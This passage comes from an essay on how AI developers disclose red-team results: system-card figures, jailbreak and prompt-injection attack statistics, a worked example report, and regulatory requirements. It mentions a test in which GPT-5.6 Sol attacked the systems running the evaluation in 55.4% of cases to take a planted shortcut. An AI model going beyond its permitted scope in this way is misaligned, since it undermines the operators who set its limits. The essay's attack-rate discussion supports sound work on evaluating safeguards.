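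OpenAI sensibly improved GPT-5.6's defenses in response to what the testers found, but an attack that failed in the first week might work on the final version. A report can deal with this by dating each round of testing and listing which attacks the testers repeated on the released version. OpenAI does give before-and-after figures for one jailbreak, the best from its automated search.

A report should also state which product its results cover. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. Sol and Terra have a new type of filter that monitors the model's internal activity, but Luna, the smallest, does not, so a jailbreak that fails on Sol may work on Luna. The distinction between products also matters for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying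 model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards so that anyone can use it.

Other parts of these cards come closer to what a penetration tester would write. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gives exact counts from Irregular's tests on real software and hardware: 5 successes in 44 easy challenges, 10 in 77 medium ones, 4 in 67 hard ones and none in 9 at the top level. Readers can use these counts to calculate that no successes in nine tries is compatible with a success rate of up to 28%, at 95% confidence. The counts also show that the card rounds its percentages down, since 10 out of 77 is 13.0% and the card gives 12%.

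The same card states the limits of its forecast of how often Sol would break OpenAI's content rules in ordinary use. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations and had Sol write the final reply. It used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models, left out any that included images or other media, and ran the forecast only for Sol. Readers can therefore see that the forecast doesn't cover Luna or conversations with images.

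The Astra card includes a fairly well-documented null result. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting shortcut, which was to attack the systems running the test. Astra never attacked them, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which serves as a positive control, did so in 55.4% of cases. OpenAI warns that the test involved only two planted services and doesn't establish that Astra would respect limits elsewhere. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of what such results can't show and recorded the change in a log at the top of the card.

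For prompt injection, the Astra card describes 1,810 attacks from two 2026 competitions, which covered coding, computer use and other tools. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Readers can see where the attacks came from, how many there were and how many attempts the estimates cover.

Anthropic's card for the 5.2 models reports an exercise in which teams used Mythos on scientific problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the card saying that 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of the 16 in another said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Teams also had operational problems, which may have come from the software around the model. The exercise measured how much the model helps people, rather than how well its safeguards hold, and participants' opinions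 are weaker evidence than a comparison group would be. But the card gives the counts, so readers can judge how much weight they deserve.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the results didn't cross its higher threshold for biological risk, but wants to know what score would have crossed it. This is a fair complaint, because a company that doesn't set a cutoff score before testing can decide afterwards that whatever score it got was low enough.

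Shorter documents omit much of this detail. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra calls its jailbreak testing "rigorous" but doesn't give the number of testers, attempts or findings. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, but doesn't give the number of requests. If there were 200, the 95% interval for Astra's refusal rate would be about 87% to 95%. If there were 2,000, it would be about 90% to 93%. Astra did better than Sol either way, but someone comparing it with a model that refused 94% would need to know how many requests were tested.

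### Computing time and tester hours

Developers often report how much effort they put into red-teaming instead of what they tested. OpenAI's figure of over 700,000 GPU hours for GPT-5.6 shows that the company took automated testing seriously, but not what it tried in its search.

Suppose a grid has 100 cells. A team that spends 700,000 hours of computing on rewording one trick for one kind of harm covers 1% of the grid. A team that spends 100 hours on each cell covers all of it with one-seventieth of the computing. This is an extreme example, but automated attackers do tend to settle on a favourite method, as happened in Climbing the Hill with appeals to authority.

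Effort figures are also hard to compare with each other. OpenAI's figure for Astra was about 200,000 hours, less than a third of its figure for GPT-5.6. But OpenAI describes the Astra figure as a partial accounting, and adds that its attackers had become more efficient, so an hour of searching found more than before. Nobody outside the company can tell from the two numbers which model was tested more thoroughly.

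Tester hours have the same weakness. Forty hours from someone who has broken several similar models are worth more than forty from a beginner, and in neither case can a reader tell from the total whether the tester tried anything in Arabic. Hours do help a reader judge how hard a particular failure is to find. If a team states exactly what it was looking for and how, the hours it spent without success suggest how much time an attacker using the same methods would need. An attacker with better methods may need far less, as the UK institute's experts did with GPT-5.6.

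A red-team report should state how many hours the testers worked alongside what they covered. When a bank commissions a ten-day penetration test, the number of days is informative because the scope shows where the testers spent them.

### An audit of nine disclosures

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers to see whether readers could calculate a failure rate from them. The documents covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, three generations of Anthropic's Claude, two of Google's Gemini and two of Meta's Llama. Kaur found only one measured outcome, presumably the one for Claude 2, for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both harmful results and trials. None of the documents included enough information about how similar the trials were to one another.

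Kaur calls the review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately, so nobody can yet check how the documents were scored. The review also counts only yes-or-no rates of harm, and its newest document dates from May 2025, several model generations ago. Irregular's results in the GPT-5.6 card show that developers now sometimes publish exact counts, though those results measure hacking ability rather than harmful replies.

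Developers could publish the missing numbers with almost no extra work. A developer that reports a failure rate of 1.2% must already have the number of failures and the number of attempts.

### Two proposals for what to report

In their 2024 review, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues proposed questions for organizers of a red-team exercise to answer before, during and after it. Kaur's 2026 template for null results has 22 fields. A developer would fill it in once for each kind of harm and each model. The table groups the main contents of both.

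| | Questions (2024) | Template (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What is the system and its version? Which safeguards does it have? What is the threat model, and why did the team choose these risks? | The kind of harm, its threat model and the type of testing |
| Testers and skill | How did the organizers choose the testers? What is their expertise? How many are outsiders, and what are their incentives? | How often the same procedure succeeds on a model known to be unsafe |
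| Effort | How much time, money and computing did the exercise use? What tools and access did testers have? | The number of trials, what counts as one trial and the number of replies per prompt |
| Coverage | Is the aim to find many kinds of flaw or to examine one? What instructions did testers get? | How closely the prompts resemble real use, and how results change with rewording and unfamiliar attacks |
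| Results | Did the exercise meet its criteria for success? Who will fix the problems, and how will they check the fixes? | The exact number of failures and the strongest claim they support |
| Uncertainty | Can someone else reproduce the exercise? | Confidence limits, similarity between prompts, the smallest difference the test could detect and how often the procedure flags an acceptable model |
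| Exclusions | What blind spots might the team have? Which details is the developer withholding, and why? | Whether the harm may be too rare for testing to rule out |

The 2024 questions and Kaur's template overlap less than one might expect. The questions are good for finding out who made the choices behind an exercise and why, but a developer could answer them all in prose without giving any of the numbers needed to calculate a failure rate. Kaur's template includes those numbers but has no field for the model's version, its safeguards or its testers, so a developer would do best to use both.

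Kaur's field for the strongest claim is especially useful because it makes the developer choose from a list of claims of increasing strength, each with the number of trials it requires. A company that ran 520 prompts without a failure could claim to have ruled out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but not one of 1 in 10,000.

Neither proposal includes a plain list of what the team didn't test, although the question about blind spots comes close, and neither has a separate entry for the judge's error rate.

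They also pay little attention to harmless requests, even though a chatbot that refused everything would pass any jailbreak test. The Astra card shows how to report results for both harmful and harmless requests. In a test of biology safeguards by SecureBio, an outside organization, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

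### Rewriting a vague sentence

In this invented example, a company announces that "extensive red-teaming found no serious issues" in its new chatbot. A full statement, with invented numbers, might read as follows.

> From March 2 to March 20, five testers from an outside firm attacked version 3.1 of the chatbot, using the interface and safeguards that customers will get. Each had at least two years' experience with jailbreaks, but none had training in chemistry or biology. They sought help with fraud, malware and explosives. Combining these three harms with ten techniques and four languages gave 120 cells. The testers tried 84 cells (70%), with 25 prompts in each and one reply per prompt. Two specialists read all 2,100 replies and found 14 lesser failures but no serious ones, which the company had defined in advance as instructions complete enough to follow. If the prompts were independent,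 the rate of serious failures on prompts like these is below 0.14%, with 95% confidence. Allowing for some similarity between prompts in the same cell, it is below about 0.3%. Each tester also spent eight hours looking for a universal jailbreak. None found one, so another tester of the same kind could still have up to a 45% chance of success. With the filters switched off, four of the five succeeded. The company then changed a filter to address the lesser failures. Version 3.2 blocked 12 of the 14 prompts that had caused them and 119 of 140 new rewordings. It refused 9 of 500 harmless requests, compared with 6 for version 3.1. Version 3.2 is the one on sale, but the testers did not repeat their other work on it. Nobody tested images, tools, conversations of more than five messages, or chemical and biological weapons. The 36 untested cells include all 30 for Hausa.

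The allowance for similarity assumes that results within a cell agree slightly more than they would by chance (a correlation of 0.1). The company should estimate this correlation from its own data.

This is less comforting than the original sentence, but a bank that plans to connect the chatbot to customer accounts can now see that it must test the tools itself. A Nigerian company can see that it has no evidence about Hausa. The line about version 3.2 is probably the most worrying, because a reader of "extensive red-teaming found no serious issues" would not guess that most of the testing was on a version that customers never used.

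The statement also shows what the company did well. It defined "serious" in advance and used people rather than a model to judge the replies. It also checked that its testers could break the chatbot with its filters off, though that was an easier target than the finished product.

### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct requirement. Companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable models, must conduct and document adversarial testing. Their technical documentation must describe in detail how they did any such testing. They keep this documentation for the EU's AI Office rather than publishing it.

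The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security asks them to send the AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers. The report should include evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of the access and resources that internal and outside testers had. Companies should also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. They are asked to publish only a summary, and only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

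The requirement to include random samples is clever because it helps officials check how a developer describes its prompts. An official who reads five of them will have some idea whether they are as diverse and realistic as the developer claims, and can then ask for more.

The 2023 US executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to give the government their red-team results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and no federal statute prescribes what a red-team report must contain. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summaries must include the results and how much outside evaluators took part. Developers may remove details to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the complete version for five years and, as far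 as they safely can, describe what kind of material they removed and why.

Standards bodies have made slower progress. In January 2026 NIST issued voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, including how to report them. The guidance doesn't cover expert red-team campaigns. The international bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification in 2025 on applying software-testing standards to AI (ISO/IEC TS 42119-2), and started work on a separate part about red-teaming.

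None of these rules requires a developer to tell the public how many attacks its testers tried or how many succeeded. A company could comply with all of them and still publish a vague sentence much like the one above, as long as it gave officials more detail.

### Objections to detailed reports

A red-team report can reasonably omit details that would help attackers, such as working jailbreaks and the exact rules that filters follow. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of its GPT-5.6 card as a public summary of an internal report, and says it left out information that attackers might use. Dates, versions and numbers of attempts would be of little use to anyone planning an attack, so security is a poor reason to withhold them.

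Exclusions are the difficult part to publish, because if a company announces that it never tested Hausa, an attacker may well start there. The company can give such details privately to government evaluators and tell the public only that the published report omits some gaps. OpenAI has already shown the UK institute the exact wording of its policies, which is surely more sensitive than a list of untested languages. The drawback is that the public must then trust the evaluators to object if the gaps are serious.

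Anthropic's public *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, is open about what it leaves out. It has a section on the scope of its redactions, and its chapter on misaligned models has sections on limitations and on considerations outside the chapter's scope. One limitation is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Forms can also turn into box-ticking. A company with three models and 14 kinds of harm would have to complete Kaur's template 42 times, for a total of 924 entries. Several of these are estimates that the company could make generously, such as how often its procedure would flag an acceptable model. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues were already worried in 2024 that red-teaming was becoming "security theater", and a long form full of plausible numbers could make inadequate testing look more convincing.

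Kaur's main answer is preregistration, which is common in medical trials. Before seeing any results, the developer would record the kinds of harm, the failure rate it wants to be able to detect, how it will choose prompts and the rule for deciding on release. This makes it harder to adjust the definitions afterwards. Spot checks like those the EU code allows would also help. It also seems sensible to require only exact counts, versions and a list of exclusions for most harms, and to keep the full template for the few where a null result is a main reason for releasing the model.

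The most serious objection is that the developer chooses what to test, so even a complete and honest report may describe a narrow exercise. Penetration testing has partly solved this by letting someone other than the client set a minimum scope. For example, the PCI rules require a business that handles card payments to run a test at least once a year that covers all the systems where it keeps card data, so it can't test only its best-protected server.

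Nobody has set a comparable minimum for language models. Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep secret sets of test prompts, and that outside evaluators run their own tests and judge whether a company's tests are good enough to support its claims. Hiring outsiders doesn't achieve this by itself. OpenAI has worked with its private red-teaming firms over many launches, and it values their familiarity with its policies and criteria. That familiarity probably makes them faster, but it also means they look for what OpenAI has asked them to find. When they report that no jailbreak met the criteria, a reader needs to know who wrote the criteria and what the testers found that didn't meet them.
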